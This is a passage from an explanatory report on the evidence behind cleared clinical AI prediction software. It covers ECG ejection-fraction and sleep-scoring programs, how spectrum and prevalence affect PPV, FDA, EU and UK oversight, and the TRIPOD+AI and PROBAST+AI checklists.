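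Both ECG programs look for a left ventricular ejection fraction of 40% or less, meaning the heart's main chamber pumps out at most 40% of its blood with each beat. An ultrasound scan (echocardiogram) measures this directly, so their reference standard is much stronger than CLEWICU's.

In the summary published by the FDA (2025), Tempus reports a sensitivity of 86%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 38%. The lower confidence limits for sensitivity and specificity were 84% and 82%, above the required 80%. Innolitics' *Bunkerhill ECG-EF* gives similar figures of 83%, 83% and 37% for the other program.

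Tempus's test was harder than a random split of its own data would have been. Its training patients were 97% White and 2% Black, while 14% of the test patients were Black. Tempus found no clinically significant differences between subgroups. But the 2,028 Black patients probably included only about 220 with a weak heart, so the sensitivity estimate for Black patients has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

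A larger problem is that the studies included only patients who had an ultrasound scan as part of ordinary care, which doctors usually order because they suspect a heart problem. The published figures imply that about 11% of patients in each study had a weak heart. The FDA (2025) cleared Bunkerhill's program to screen at-risk adults who have not been diagnosed with a weak heart, and the company expects doctors to use it in primary, urgent and emergency care. In the primary care trial by Yao and colleagues, clinicians newly diagnosed the problem in only about 2% of patients. At that prevalence, a program with Tempus's sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of 9%, so doctors would order about 11 scans to find one case, compared with 2.6 at the studies' prevalence. Sensitivity may also be lower in people whom no doctor had reason to scan.

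Two other programs have similar problems. Viz HCM looks for an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. The company selected 291 patients with the condition and 2,905 without it, a prevalence of 9%. About one adult in 500 has the condition, so a PPV from this sample would be far higher than the PPV in general screening. Tempus used chart review as the reference standard for its program that predicts atrial fibrillation (AF) within a year, so reviewers could find AF only in patients whose doctors had already found it.

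### Scoring sleep recordings

The sleep programs divide a night's recording into sleep stages and count pauses in breathing. The companies compared the programs' results with a clinician's scoring, but trained scorers often disagree about sleep stages, so a program can match one clinician and differ from another. The companies also aimed to show no statistically significant difference from an older program, but with 201 patients, a lack of significance does not rule out a difference that matters.

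For DeepRESP, the company removed signals from fuller recordings to imitate simple home tests that do not record brain waves. This tests whether the software works with fewer signals, but not how well it works on recordings from the simpler equipment.

None of these five studies tested whether clinicians would act on the output or whether patients would do better. eCART, which warns of deterioration on hospital wards, is more like the Epic models. Its maker tested it on 1.77 million past hospital encounters and then prospectively on 205,946 more, comparing scores with deterioration or death in the next 24 hours. The prospective test is stronger evidence, provided that clinicians' responses to the scores did not alter the outcomes. But comparing scores with outcomes can only measure accuracy, however large the study.

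### Monitoring after authorisation

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), published in September, the FDA acknowledged that companies test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. It asked how hospitals and companies measure performance in use, what should trigger a closer look, how clinicians' behaviour affects results, and how experts and automated tools divide the checking. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA said the request was for discussion only and proposed no new policy.

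The FDA's work on real-world evidence in 2026 has dealt largely with applications. According to *CDRH and Real-World Evidence*, the agency held a public meeting on the guidance in February, published the 73 examples in April, and updated its application forms to match the guidance. Three of the 73 decisions, all for heart valves, came with a follow-up study based on routine data. A hospital that buys cleared software therefore still has to do its own monitoring for drift.

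### The EU and the UK

The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. Manufacturers must also keep collecting clinical data afterwards. Hospitals that build a model for their own use face lighter rules. The EU's AI Act will add requirements on data quality and human oversight for many of these devices.

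In Great Britain, older rules still put much medical software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products. The regulator plans to move more software into higher classes, and since June 2025 manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. Neither system generally requires a randomised trial before prediction software can be sold.

### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

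Regulators see a company's full application, but doctors and hospitals usually have only a published paper. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist by Collins, Moons and colleagues, lists 27 items that authors should report, whether their model uses regression or machine learning. PROBAST+AI, which Moons, Damen and colleagues published in 2025, helps readers judge a study. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering patients and data sources, predictors, outcomes and analysis. Readers use the answers to rate the risk of bias and how well the study fits the intended use.

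| Problem | What TRIPOD+AI asks authors to report | What PROBAST+AI helps a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Eligibility rules and the flow of patients through the study | Whether the patients suit the model's purpose |
| Outcome label | Its definition, timing and method of assessment | Whether the label is sound and applied consistently |
| Missing results | How researchers handled them | Whether the method could bias the results |
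| Treatment | Treatments that patients received | Little directly |
| Differences between hospitals | Variation in accuracy across sites, if examined | Whether the study's setting matches the reader's |

A paper can follow TRIPOD+AI and still describe a poor study. If the four-system study had reported its first-hour exclusion without further comment, it would have satisfied the checklist, but readers would still have had to work out that the 60% sensitivity did not cover all sepsis cases. Readers can use PROBAST+AI to ask that kind of question, but the answer depends on judgement, so they may disagree.

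Both tools are weaker on models that predict repeatedly. TRIPOD+AI includes the time horizon as a reporting item, but neither tool specifies whether to score a sepsis alert per visit or per prediction, a choice that changed the AUROC at Tufts from 0.86 to 0.62. Neither tool would reliably reveal that a model's alerts had changed the outcomes in its test data. They also weren't designed to establish whether patients benefit, which requires the comparative studies described in the previous two sections.
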